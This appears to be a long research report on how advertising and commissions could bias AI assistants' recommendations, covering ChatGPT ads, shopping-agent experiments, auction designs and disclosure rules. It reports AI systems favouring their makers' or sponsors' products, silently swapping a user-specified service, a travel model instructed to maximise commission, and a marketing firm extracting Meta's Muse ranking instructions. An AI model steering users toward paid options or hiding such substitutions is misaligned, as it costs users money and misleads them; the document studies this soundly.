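The effect on patients could be small. The model often switched between appropriate treatments, and the ads didn't clearly increase recommendations of plainly inferior drugs or unsupported supplements. The researchers didn't measure what patients or doctors would do with the advice. But an equally suitable drug can cost far more, and a reader would see nothing wrong with the answer.

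This was another laboratory test, and its setup resembles the one OpenAI avoids by keeping ads away from the model that writes the answers. But a user who shares an ad with ChatGPT, perhaps to ask whether the product is any good, puts the model in much the same position as those in the study. The subject matters more now that OpenAI accepts some health ads, under rules that changed four times between March and August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

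Agents read much more outside material than chatbots do. An agent's model can read an ad as text, even if Perplexity is right that agents have no eyeballs for Amazon's ads. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for such ads in tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. For example, an agent might send "cabin suitcase" to a shopping tool and get back a list of products, some of them paid placements.

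Researchers found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 public tool servers, or 0.57 per cent, and 226 servers returned ads when queried. Of the 6,499 ads examined, only 9.3 per cent were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and 42.2 per cent gave no sign of being ads, such as the advertiser's name or a statement that the operator earns a fee. Most of the ads were affiliate links that the tool's operator had probably added. Queries that showed an intention to buy produced substantially different ads from other queries on the same subject.

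These tools are in public use, but Pouryousef and colleagues recorded only what the servers sent to agents, not what agents told their users. Missing labels could affect both agents and users. The paper cites two experiments in which a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose an item, so an agent that receives an unlabelled ad lacks a reason for caution. Even if OpenAI kept every promise about its own ads, its assistant could still pass on a paid recommendation from someone else's tool.

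### Whether people notice ads in a reply

The classic user study, *GenAI Advertising* by Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), predates ads in ChatGPT. They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's models. It identified each conversation's topic, profiled the user from the chat, and picked one of ten suitable products at random, which simulated an auction. The model then worked that product into its reply. For example, someone planning a holiday might receive an itinerary built around the advertised travel company.

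The 179 participants used a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Of those shown labelled ads, 49 per cent didn't notice any advertising. That group was probably about 60 people, a third of the sample, so the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies with no ads. When the ads were labelled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Tang and Shin (2026) write in a later article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, that many participants felt the AI had affected their decisions.

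Tang and colleagues also ran the model on standard tests with and without the instruction to advertise. With the instruction, its performance fell by roughly 2 per cent on some of them. The loss is small, but these tests don't measure the quality of shopping advice, and a model that does maths as well as before can still recommend a flight at twice the price of another.

The finding about labels doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT. Tang and colleagues put the ad in the text and the disclosure in a corner of the screen, whereas OpenAI puts both in a separate box. The study is more relevant to companies that put ads closer to the answer, as Google does in some of its AI Overviews, and to OpenAI if it makes its ads "very native".

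### Auctions for part of an answer

OpenAI's format doesn't allow ads inside generated text, but economists and computer scientists have begun to design auctions for them. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) looks for a way to place an ad where it fits, without delaying the reply or showing advertisers users' private prompts. In the paper's example, a reply about a family trip to New York may move from sights to hotels, transport and the budget, and each part suits different advertisers.

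*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) goes further and lets bids affect the wording. The model writes its answer in segments, such as sentences, and holds an auction for each one. The chance of a particular next segment $y_t$ is

$$P(y_t) = \sum_{i=0}^{n} q_i \, P_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, a_i)$$

Here $x$ is the user's question, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the ordinary model. Each $a_i$ is one advertiser's material, except $a_0$, which is unpaid content. The auction sets the weights $q_i$, which add up to 1.

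Suppose two luggage makers take part, and the auction gives the unpaid content a weight of 0.6, the first maker 0.3 and the second 0.1. Suppose also that the model would name the first brand 5 per cent of the time when working from unpaid content, 80 per cent of the time from that brand's ad and 2 per cent of the time from its rival's ad. The probability that the brand appears is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 27 per cent. This is more than five times the 5 per cent it would get from unpaid content alone, even though unpaid content still has most of the weight.

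The auction is designed to maximize expected revenue under two conditions. Each advertiser's best strategy must be to bid what the ad is worth to them, whatever their rivals bid, and no advertiser may end up worse off by taking part. The design is also meant to balance revenue against fidelity, meaning how close the answer is to what the model would have written without ads.

Fidelity protects users only indirectly, because changing a single word, such as the name of the recommended hotel, leaves a reply almost identical but can still cost the user a lot of money. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* defines social welfare as the combined benefit to advertisers and the platform, which leaves users out even more plainly. Both papers propose designs, so neither shows what happens to real users when a company adopts one.

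### Answers shaped to sell

Without any advertiser's involvement, OpenAI could also train its model to mention more products because that brings in more clicks. At $3 a click and Harvey's figure for the cost of an answer, one extra click pays for about 900 answers, so even a small rise in clicks would be tempting.

OpenAI promises that "Answers are optimized based on what's most helpful to you", which would rule out training the model to sell more. But OpenAI decides how to measure helpfulness. If people who click on products also tend to give answers a thumbs-up, the company could train the model to sell more while believing it was only making answers more helpful.

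No experiment described here tests whether advertising revenue has changed how a company trains its assistant. The nearest evidence concerns models that favour particular companies for other reasons. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* reviews a study in which models ranked AI products connected with the models' owners about 0.2 places higher than test scores justified. In another study, on programming, seven models systematically favoured certain providers and sometimes replaced a service the user had specified without telling the user. The review found only two relevant studies of health advice for consumers, and neither showed systematic commercial steering.

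These biases show that a model can favor a company without a visible ad. They also weaken the case against advertising in particular, because a model could favor its maker's products even in an assistant funded entirely by subscriptions.

### Ads below an unchanged answer

Even if OpenAI keeps its promise and the answer is the same with or without the ad, the user may still end up worse off by clicking on it. If ChatGPT recommends three good suitcases and an ad below shows a fourth, some people will mistake the fourth for another recommendation despite the label. Others will know it is an ad and click because it is convenient.

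Sostav's *Более 14% рекламы в ChatGPT не соответствует запросам пользователей* (2026), in Russian, reports that more than 14 per cent of ChatGPT's ads didn't match the user's request, and that the share exceeded half in some categories. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) adds that ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate but that the problem came after the click. These figures, which come from the deployed product, suggest wasted attention more than bad advice, since an ad for garden furniture below an answer about tax is unlikely to mislead anyone. A relevant ad for an inferior product is more dangerous, but it counts as a success when only relevance is measured.

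Search engines offer better evidence about separate ads, because they have shown ads beside results for decades. In *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, Sahni and Zhang (2024) analysed an experiment on 3.3 million American users of a search engine, which made its ads less prominent for some of them. Those people used the search engine less than people who saw the usual ads. The usual ads also sent more traffic to newer websites, which unpaid results can be slow to include.

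This is evidence against the view that ads are only a nuisance, and it supports Simo's argument that ads help people discover small businesses. But using a search engine more doesn't prove that people made better purchases. Also, people who search expect to compare several links, whereas someone who asks an assistant for the best suitcase may take the first one it names.

### Whether ad revenue can improve answers

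Ads may also pay for better answers than free users would otherwise get. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model of a company that offers several tiers of an AI service and chooses how good each tier is and how many ads it carries. Ads make the answers less valuable to users, but the revenue gives the company a reason to supply a better AI model.

The paper then adds a legal cap on advertising. In Washington, Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their ads and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors. In the paper, fewer ads would improve answers if the company changed nothing else, but it responds to the lost revenue by lowering quality. Under a moderate cap, users on some of the cheaper tiers can still gain overall, because they lose less from the weaker model than they gain from seeing fewer ads. A tighter cap leaves even less money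 for quality.

Whether ads leave free users better off depends on how good a model the operator could afford without them. Suppose that, on a made-up scale, ads let an operator give free users a model worth 80 points but take away 5, leaving 75. Free users would be better off with ads if the operator could otherwise afford only a 70-point model, but worse off if it could afford a 78-point one. *Monetizing Intelligence* assumes that ads reduce the value of answers, so it can't show whether, or by how much, they do so in ChatGPT.

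The argument also depends on ad revenue being spent on the free tier, but OpenAI hasn't promised to spend a fixed share of it there.

### Trust and use since the launch

OpenAI has released very little about how ads affect trust. On 26 March 2026, about six weeks after the American test began, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed ads. It gave no figures and didn't explain how it measured trust. OpenAI has since changed the programme a great deal, so the March result may no longer hold.

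The free tier has kept growing, so ads at least haven't driven people away in large numbers. Nobody outside the company can tell how many more people would have joined without ads, or whether existing users now rely on ChatGPT less when choosing what to buy.

People seem fairly willing to accept ads in exchange for free access. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found this among its consumer panel, although the panel disliked ads that blur information and promotion. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) also found that free users preferred an ad-funded service, while paying subscribers preferred to keep their subscriptions. These are stated preferences about the exchange, and people can sensibly accept ads without knowing whether the ads affect the answers.

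Trust is a poor measure of answer quality. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study rated replies with hidden ads as more credible and helpful than replies without them. An operator that secretly sold placements in its answers might therefore see its trust figures hold steady or rise. A company that relies on those figures to detect harm could miss bias that users can't see.

### No independent audit of the answers

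Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of ChatGPT's answers with and without ads since ads launched in February 2026. Writing in November, Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, by Lurie and her colleagues. It examined who saw ads and what the ads promoted, but didn't test whether advertising had changed the answers. According to Communicate Online, the researchers used 335 different prompts and found that the ads mostly promoted companies instead of individual products.

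*1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a company called Empirank examined 182 recommended businesses and found 24 incorrect claims about them, plus another 479 it couldn't confirm. Language models made mistakes about businesses before any of them carried ads, so without an ad-free comparison, we can't tell whether advertising contributed to these errors.

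Researchers could run a proper test. An effect as large as the one in the drug-ad study, from 35 to 47.6 per cent, would usually show up in about 240 answers from accounts with ads and 240 from accounts without. Detecting a change from 35 to 37 per cent would take about 9,000 of each. Both figures assume independent answers, a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Even the larger test is feasible, since Lurie and her colleagues ran far more conversations than it would need.

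Accounts that differ only in their ads are hard to find, because subscribers may get a stronger model and free users who turn off ads get a more limited service. Researchers could clear each account's memory and ask the same questions at the same time, but they would also need OpenAI to confirm that the same model answered every question.

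## Whether commissions bias recommendations too

In Wu and colleagues' flight experiment, the sponsoring airlines paid the operator extra commission. Altman's equal cut would remove that incentive to favor sponsors, but the operator would still earn more from a more expensive hotel because the cut is a percentage of the price. The more weight the operator gives to its own revenue, the more this difference could distort a ranking.

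### Adding the fee to the ranking

Suppose an assistant gives each option $i$ a score:

$$S_i = u_i + w\,r_i\,p_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the option's value to the user after paying for it, $p_i$ is its price and $r_i$ is the take rate, so $r_i p_i$ is the fee. The weight $w$ measures how much the operator's revenue counts. At $w = 0$ the assistant ranks options purely by benefit to the user, as answer independence requires, and at $w = 1$ it counts a dollar of fees as much as a dollar of benefit to the user.

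Training a model on completed bookings could raise $w$ above zero even if nobody writes $w$ into the software.

Now take option A, which is better for the user than option B. The assistant still ranks B higher when

$$w\,(r_B p_B - r_A p_A) > u_A - u_B$$

The left side is the extra fee from B, multiplied by its weight $w$. The right side is what the user loses by getting B. If every seller pays the same rate $r$, the left side becomes $w\,r\,(p_B - p_A)$, so an equal rate rules out this mistake only when A costs at least as much as B. The inequality also means that the user can never lose more than $w$ times the difference in fees.

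The table applies this to one night away at a take rate of 10 per cent. The values to the user are invented and measured against staying at home. The last two columns use $w = 1$.

| Option | Value to the user | Fee at 10% | Score with the 10% fee | Score with a flat $20 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 hotel outside the scheme | $10 | $0 | 10 | 10 |
| $150 hotel in the scheme | $5 | $15 | 20 | 25 |
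| Not travelling | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $250 hotel in the scheme | −$2 | $25 | 23 | 18 |

An honest assistant would recommend the hotel outside the scheme. With the 10 per cent fee, the $250 hotel comes first, although it is the only option that leaves the user worse off than staying at home. The user loses $12 compared with the best choice, and the operator gains $25.

A smaller weight does less harm. The outside hotel ranks first until $w$ reaches a third. Above that, the $150 hotel in the scheme ranks first, and the $250 hotel replaces it only when $w$ exceeds 0.7. At Altman's example rate of 2 per cent, these thresholds would be five times as high. A low commission rate therefore protects users even if the operator isn't perfectly disinterested, but it also brings in less money for the free tier.

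The operator's one reason to prefer cheaper hotels is that people are more likely to book them. If 40 per cent of users would accept the $150 hotel and 20 per cent the $250 one, recommending the cheaper hotel earns the operator $6 on average, compared with $5 for the other. This incentive depends on users seeing the price and refusing if it is too high. It would weaken if users let an agent spend up to a preset limit without asking, as OpenAI expects them to do eventually.

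### Economic models of paid advisers

In *Paying for prominence*, Armstrong and Zhou (2011) modelled a salesman whose suppliers choose how much commission to pay him. He promotes the product with the highest commission and steers uninformed customers towards the more expensive one. An AI assistant's operator would prevent this bidding if it charged every seller the same rate and kept refusing higher offers.

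The same paper describes a better way for sellers to compete for attention. Customers on a price comparison site look at the cheapest product first, so sellers cut prices to get first place. Prices are lower when searching is harder, because first place is then worth more to sellers. An assistant that listed the cheapest suitable product first could have a similar effect.

A high commission may do harm even if every seller pays it. *Competition for prominence*, a model of two retailers and an intermediary, includes cases in which the better retailer always wins the prominent place. In these cases, the better retailer has to cut its price to win if the commission is low, but can charge a monopoly price and still win if the commission is high.

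Cowen expected competition between agents to keep commissions low. Edelman and Wright's *Price Coherence* gives a reason to doubt this. When a product costs the same through every intermediary, buyers choose the one that offers them the most benefits and ignore the fees, because sellers pay them. An assistant that charged hotels 15 per cent could then attract more users than one that charged 5 per cent, by spending the difference on a better model. Cowen's traveller can book through an agent that charges a lower commission, but has no reason to unless the hotel offers a lower price there.

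Commissions can also improve advice. In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2012) found that commissions make advisers on financial products and health services respond to supply-side conditions such as sellers' costs. A seller with low costs can afford a larger commission, which may lead advisers to direct customers to a product that is cheaper to supply. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, Ottaviani says that this competition "adds efficiency". But this measure of efficiency includes sellers' profits, so an efficient recommendation may not be the best one for the user. Altman's equal rate would also remove this efficiency gain, since a low-cost hotel couldn't offer a higher commission to reveal its advantage.

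An intermediary can also profit by making search worse. Hagiu's *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* gives two reasons it might make people search longer than they want to. It may earn enough more from each visitor who stays to make up for those who leave, and it can influence the prices that shops charge. An assistant could likewise profit by recommending a second-best hotel first, as long as the extra revenue outweighed the loss from users who left.

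Earning commission gives an assistant's operator a motive similar to a seller's to recommend buying something rather than nothing. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) models a firm that tells each customer whether to buy its product, which customers can judge only after trying it. Under some conditions, the firm in the model recommends purchases that reduce overall welfare.

None of these models shows that commissions must distort an AI's choices. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a platform earns commissions from the sellers it hosts, while its AI can find products from any seller. Once every product is accessible, changing which sellers the platform hosts affects its commission income but not what people buy. The commission is harmless here because the AI doesn't act on it, which is the case $w = 0$. Both the platform and its customers can gain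 from the AI in this model, but the design the platform prefers doesn't guarantee that either will.

### Biases that nobody pays for

Experiments on shopping agents have found large biases, many of them unrelated to fees. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed an agent eight products in two rows of four. They asked it to buy something suitable for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges to measure the effect of each.

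All three models in the main experiment preferred the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about 4.5 per cent of the time if it was at the bottom right, and about five times as often if it was second or third in the top row. A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would still choose it just as often. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference.

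Badges also affected which products the agents chose. If a product had a 10 per cent chance of selection, a "Sponsored" tag lowered that chance to between 7.9 and 8.9 per cent, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" badge, which is the shop's own endorsement, raised it to between 19.9 and 42.6 per cent. A shop could award that badge for commercial reasons.

The position bias switched from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. This suggests that the bias was an accident of training, since a bias that served paying sellers would presumably depend on who paid.

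In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found a different bias in a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. The first business to make an offer won 60 to 100 per cent of the time, though its rivals' offers were just as good. Replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. The better models showed little preference for businesses listed first in the search results, so the bias arose later, when offers came in one after another. The customers' agents had no interest of their own, so Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in the market to agents' mistakes.

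Language models may also buy too much. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a test based on 31,865 real shopping sessions, in which models tended to make more purchases than the human shoppers had. An operator that earned commissions would have a reason not to correct this.

An agent can still be less biased than the shop it visits. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compares agents' choices between sellers on Amazon with those of Amazon's Buy Box, which picks a default seller for each product. The agents gave more weight to price and ratings, while the Buy Box heavily favoured goods that Amazon sold or shipped itself.

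### When sellers can buy the bias

A quirk adds another term to the score:

$$S_i = u_i + b_i + w\,r_i\,p_i$$

The term $b_i$ might come from a product's position on the page. It starts as a random error, but if a shop auctions its top positions, sellers can pay for a higher $b_i$. Money then affects the agent's choice even if the agent's operator earns no fee and $w$ is zero.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models how this could happen without anyone planning it. The shop adjusts its ranking to earn more, and sellers adjust their listings to sell more. By trial and error, both find that they make more money by exploiting the agent's preference for early options, and the shop can do this without knowing that the preference exists.

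In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents resist a shop that favours some products. They built nine mock marketplaces and gave agents tasks with exactly one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements. One version of each shop presented everything neutrally, while the other promoted randomly chosen products using eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement and prices that left out part of the cost. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6 per cent of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3 per cent of the time in the shops that used the sales techniques.

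Sponsored placement worsened purchases more than any other single technique. When GPT-5.6 Sol was set to reason only briefly, sponsored placement cut the share of general shopping tasks in which it bought the best product from 100 to 63.3 per cent. In a separate test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, the agent opened the product's page in 45 of 60 trials but never bought it. Afterwards, it opened the page in every trial and bought the product in 48. Allouah and colleagues found a small penalty for a "Sponsored" tag, but this doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result because they measured the tag separately from the position that a sponsor buys.

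How well an assistant resists shops' steering depends on the model and on how much computing the operator allows it. At low effort, with all eight techniques in use, GPT-5.6 Luna never bought the best product and Sol bought it 51.7 per cent of the time. At high effort, Sol bought it 90 per cent of the time. Free users who get a cheaper model may therefore be steered more, whoever pays for the assistant. In a shop with 2,112 products per task, Sol never found the best product even at high effort, because it stopped on the first of 88 pages in all 50 trials.

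Wu and colleagues' flight tests are the closest evidence on commissions because the assistant's operator had the commercial interest, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiment the shop did. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) adds a simulated travel agency whose model had instructions to "maximize platform commission". Another model played the traveller and read either the agency's message or a plain statement of the price and commission. A fixed rule then turned its impressions into a decision. In 143 borderline cases, the agency's message led to an acceptance rate 7.7 percentage points higher than the plain statement did.

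That figure is weak evidence about commissions. Liu compared a sales message with a bare description, so friendlier writing alone could explain the difference. Liu also had the agency write messages aimed at the traveller's satisfaction, but didn't use them in this comparison. Both models were small. When a second model played the traveller, the increase was 3.5 points and wasn't statistically significant. With a larger sample it became significant, but fell to about 3 points.

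Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu compared equal commissions with unequal ones. Researchers could test Altman's version by asking a model to choose among the same hotels under a 10 per cent fee, a flat fee and no fee, changing nothing else. If the model chose more expensive hotels only under the percentage fee, that fee would have to be the cause.

### The instructions reported for Muse

*Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes instructions for ranking products that the marketing firm Profound says it extracted from Muse on 25 September. Profound shared them with the publication State of Brand and warns that Meta may have changed them since. Profound sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands, so it benefits when brands worry about their ranking.

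Muse's first instruction is to save the shopper money. It then discards products that don't match the request, look poor in quality or cost much more or less than is normal for their type. Under the instructions, it is "imperative" that the top five come from well-known merchants or websites. Muse also prefers brands that sell directly over resellers.

These rules don't rank sellers by what they pay, and they predate Zuckerberg's October announcement of a fee. They also have an obvious innocent purpose, because a suspiciously cheap suitcase from an unknown shop may be a fake. But like a commission, they remove some bargains and hold back small sellers, the businesses Simo hopes ads will help.

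Muse searches Meta's product catalogue and the open web, where by default it checks up to three merchants' sites and returns up to ten products. Users can complete a purchase inside the chat only if the product is in Meta's catalogue. OpenAI gave a similar advantage to shops with Instant Checkout. Muse can also pay on other sites with a single-use card number, but it asks for approval first, according to *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (Rijo, 2026).

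Meta could easily charge for sales from its catalogue, but a test by Profound shows no sign that Muse already favours them. Profound ran 50 shopping prompts through one account. The catalogue typically supplied about 60 candidates and the web four, yet Muse usually showed four products from the web and two from the catalogue. The test covered only one retail category.

Hagiu and Jullien's *Designing a Two-Sided Platform*, an early paper on diverted search, also suggests that fees don't explain the preference for famous merchants. In its model, an intermediary is more likely to make its search worse when it earns more from the lesser-known shop than from the popular one, but Muse sends people towards popular shops. Profound could repeat its test once Meta starts charging. A shift from web products to catalogue products would be a warning sign that commissions were biasing recommendations.

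### Which remedies remove which bias

The hotel example shows why no change to the fee alone solves the whole problem.

| Remedy | Bias towards more expensive options | Bias towards participating sellers | Bias towards buying at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage from every participating seller | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Same flat fee for every booking | Removed | Remains | Remains |
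| Fees hidden from the ranking model | Reduced, but prices reveal which fees are larger | Reduced, but checkout options can reveal who pays | Reduced, unless training rewards purchases |
| User pays a subscription and no seller pays commission | Removed | Removed | Removed |

With a flat commission of $20, the assistant ranks the $150 hotel in the scheme above the $250 one. But it still ranks both above the better hotel outside the scheme and above staying at home. If the user paid the $20 for each booking instead, the assistant would earn the same from every hotel, including the one outside the scheme, but it would still earn nothing by advising against the trip.

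Hiding the fees from the ranking model prevents it from using them directly, but may not remove the bias. If all hotels pay the same percentage, the more expensive hotel pays the larger commission. If the operator trains the model on revenue, the model could therefore learn to favour expensive hotels without any data on commissions.

The bias can also enter before the ranking begins. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests a shopping assistant in which one model questions the user and another, with no information about sponsors, chooses the product. Across 40 cases with neutral questions, the second model chose the sponsored product 40 per cent of the time. When the first model asked a question designed to bring out the sponsored product's strengths, the share rose to 70 per cent. The targeted question made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none. A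 hotel assistant could introduce this bias by asking whether the user would like a pool but not whether street noise keeps them awake.

The shoppers and products were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real users. Telling the questioning model about the sponsor's incentive, without asking it to target its questions, changed no final choices. But the experiment shows that an operator has to keep fees from influencing any part of the conversation, including the questions, not just the final ranking.

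Hiding commissions from the model also doesn't remove the company's own interest in earning them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that when a company profits from keeping users engaged, correcting its system's output leaves the conflict of interest in place, because the company makes every later decision with the same incentive. Similarly, an operator could hide commissions from its model today and still choose next year's model because that one sells more hotel rooms. The paper suggests independent review of training and evaluation, which would at least let an outsider examine such a choice.

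*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends separate agents for advising buyers and for selling. The assistant that advises buyers wouldn't act as a "commission engine" for merchants, and a merchant that wanted a sales agent would provide its own, clearly labelled. This would keep the adviser neutral but remove the commission. The merchant could instead pay for access to users, as in OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, but the free tier would then depend on advertising again.

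A subscription without commissions makes the fee zero for every option, which removes all three biases from the formula. In *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien (2013) conclude more cautiously that platforms charging both sides have weaker incentives to divert consumers' search than platforms that don't charge consumers for access. Those incentives can still be strong enough to matter, so the subscribers Meta wants for Muse would be safer from biased recommendations if Meta charged no commission on their purchases.

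Users can protect themselves to some extent by asking a second assistant. Maier and colleagues expect comparison services to limit how much more a sponsored product can cost, since checking a recommendation costs a fraction of a cent in computing. A second assistant helps if it isn't paid by the same sellers and the user thinks to ask it, but it doesn't help someone who has let an agent buy without approval.

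Better agents could resist steering by shops, though not by their own operators. Li and colleagues wrote a procedure that makes an agent commit to the user's goal before browsing and check its choice before paying. With this procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 80 per cent of the time in the large shop where it had previously never done so.

### Disclosure rules in the United States and the EU

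The US Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides call for clear disclosure of a financial connection that people wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust a recommendation. This is why product review sites tell readers about affiliate links. A commission is a financial connection even when every seller pays the same, so an operator would be unwise to hide it. However, the guides apply to endorsements in advertising, and it isn't settled when an assistant's own recommendation counts as one.

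European consumer law deals more directly with payments for a higher place. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires companies that show search results to clearly disclose ads and any payments made specifically for a higher ranking. According to the 2019 law that added this rule, a higher commission can count as such a payment, but ordinary listing fees generally don't. A hotel that paid a 15 per cent commission instead of 10 to move up the list would therefore need a label. If every hotel paid 10 per cent and the operator ignored the fees when ranking, the rule probably wouldn't require one.

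In 2019 the EU also required platforms to explain to the businesses that use them how payments can affect ranking. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that undermine people's ability to make free and informed decisions, although an assistant may not always count as an online platform. Liu complains that none of these rules specifies how to measure steering, so a company can comply without knowing how often its assistant recommends a worse hotel because of the fee.

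Telling people which products are sponsored may not change their choices much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot. A fifth of the books, chosen at random, were sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2 per cent did, compared with 22.4 per cent of those using search. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the chatbot's figure to 55.5 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

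Position alone had little effect on these human shoppers. When the chatbot put the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent of people chose one, which wasn't significantly more than with search. Most of the effect came from the persuasive wording, which a label beside a book doesn't change.

Ottaviani says mandatory disclosure of commissions is good policy when an adviser has no reputation to protect. But in his model with Inderst, it can have unintended costs when advisers already care about their customers, because it discourages commissions that would have directed people to efficient sellers. This objection is weaker for an equal commission rate, which doesn't direct people to efficient sellers anyway.

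A label also has limited use when every hotel in the scheme pays the same percentage, because they would all carry the same label. Users would learn more if the assistant stated the amount, for example "we earn $25 if you book this hotel and $15 if you book that one". But they still wouldn't learn about a better hotel outside the scheme if the assistant left it off the list.

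## How much commissions could earn compared with advertising

A $25 commission on one hotel booking is far more than ChatGPT's ads bring in from the average free user in a year. But an operator earns that commission only if users book through the assistant and sellers agree to pay for the sale. OpenAI tried to attract both with Instant Checkout and gave up after about five months.

### Instant Checkout, September 2025 to March 2026

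On 29 September 2025, OpenAI opened Instant Checkout to Americans on the free, Plus and Pro tiers. At first they could buy only from American sellers on Etsy, one item at a time. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon", and sellers would pay a "small fee" on each completed purchase.

In January 2026, Shopify confirmed that its merchants would pay 4 per cent on sales through ChatGPT's checkout from 26 January, according to Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics*. Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026) notes that this was on top of Shopify's own charges, while selling through Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot was still free. At 4 per cent, OpenAI would have earned $4.80 on the $120 suitcase.

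Very few Shopify merchants joined. The Information counted about a dozen. *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, from the research firm Forrester, reports that Shopify put the number closer to 30 and climbing. OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, so those merchants can't have paid the 4 per cent fee for much more than five weeks. Later that month OpenAI wrote that the first version hadn't given merchants enough flexibility. The company said it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products.

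### Why it sold so little

Merchants thought the 4 per cent fee on purchases through ChatGPT's checkout was too expensive, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026). Amazon typically charges its merchants 15 per cent, but it brings them far more customers than the few who came through ChatGPT's checkout. Merchants can also refuse a fee more easily when rival assistants charge nothing.

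The fee can explain why shops stayed out, but not why so few people bought from the shops that took part. OpenAI said the fee didn't affect prices, so shoppers had no reason to avoid it. Etsy made millions of items available but didn't see a large volume of sales, its spokesperson told Modern Retail (*What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout*, 2026).

The only hard number comes from Walmart, which put about 200,000 products into Instant Checkout. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told Wired in March 2026 that these products converted at about a third of the rate of those that sent the shopper to Walmart's own site. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) treats this as a sign that shoppers still prefer to buy the old-fashioned way. But the comparison wasn't an experiment, so the two groups of products may have differed, and someone who clicks through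 to a shop may already be keener to buy.

Danker blamed the one-item limit. People build up a basket over several days, and he said they feared that buying items separately in ChatGPT would bring them five boxes. The sales records in PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped* fit this explanation, since the products that sold well tended to be expensive enough to avoid the extra charges on small orders.

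Vitamin and protein supplements also sold well, particularly to people who had asked ChatGPT about weight-loss drugs and been advised to get more nutrients. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's fee influenced that advice, but this is a real case of a health question leading to a commission, like the earlier example of back pain and a mattress.

The feature also had technical faults. Its product information was sometimes out of date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine Early AI Commerce Strategies*, and Forrester describes shoppers being offered goods that were out of stock or that the shop had never meant to sell through the feature. Digital Commerce 360 reports that sales tax and changing prices also caused problems.

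Retailers had their own reasons to want the checkout back. With Instant Checkout, they couldn't offer coupons, loyalty points or store pickup, or suggest other products. For example, Walmart couldn't suggest a cable to someone buying a television, who would probably need one.

Another explanation is that people use ChatGPT for research and don't want to buy there. The Information reported that OpenAI's staff had noticed this. In a Forrester survey from March 2026, regular users of AI answer services in the United States, Britain and Canada ranked buying inside the service as their least common activity and looking up products as one of their two most common. Andy Szanger of the technology firm CDW thinks people weren't ready, according to Retail Brew's *Why agentic shopping adoption remains low despite the hype*. The article also cites a survey by the logistics company Radial, in which 58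 per cent of consumers said they would be open to ordering through an AI assistant, but only 6 per cent had tried it.

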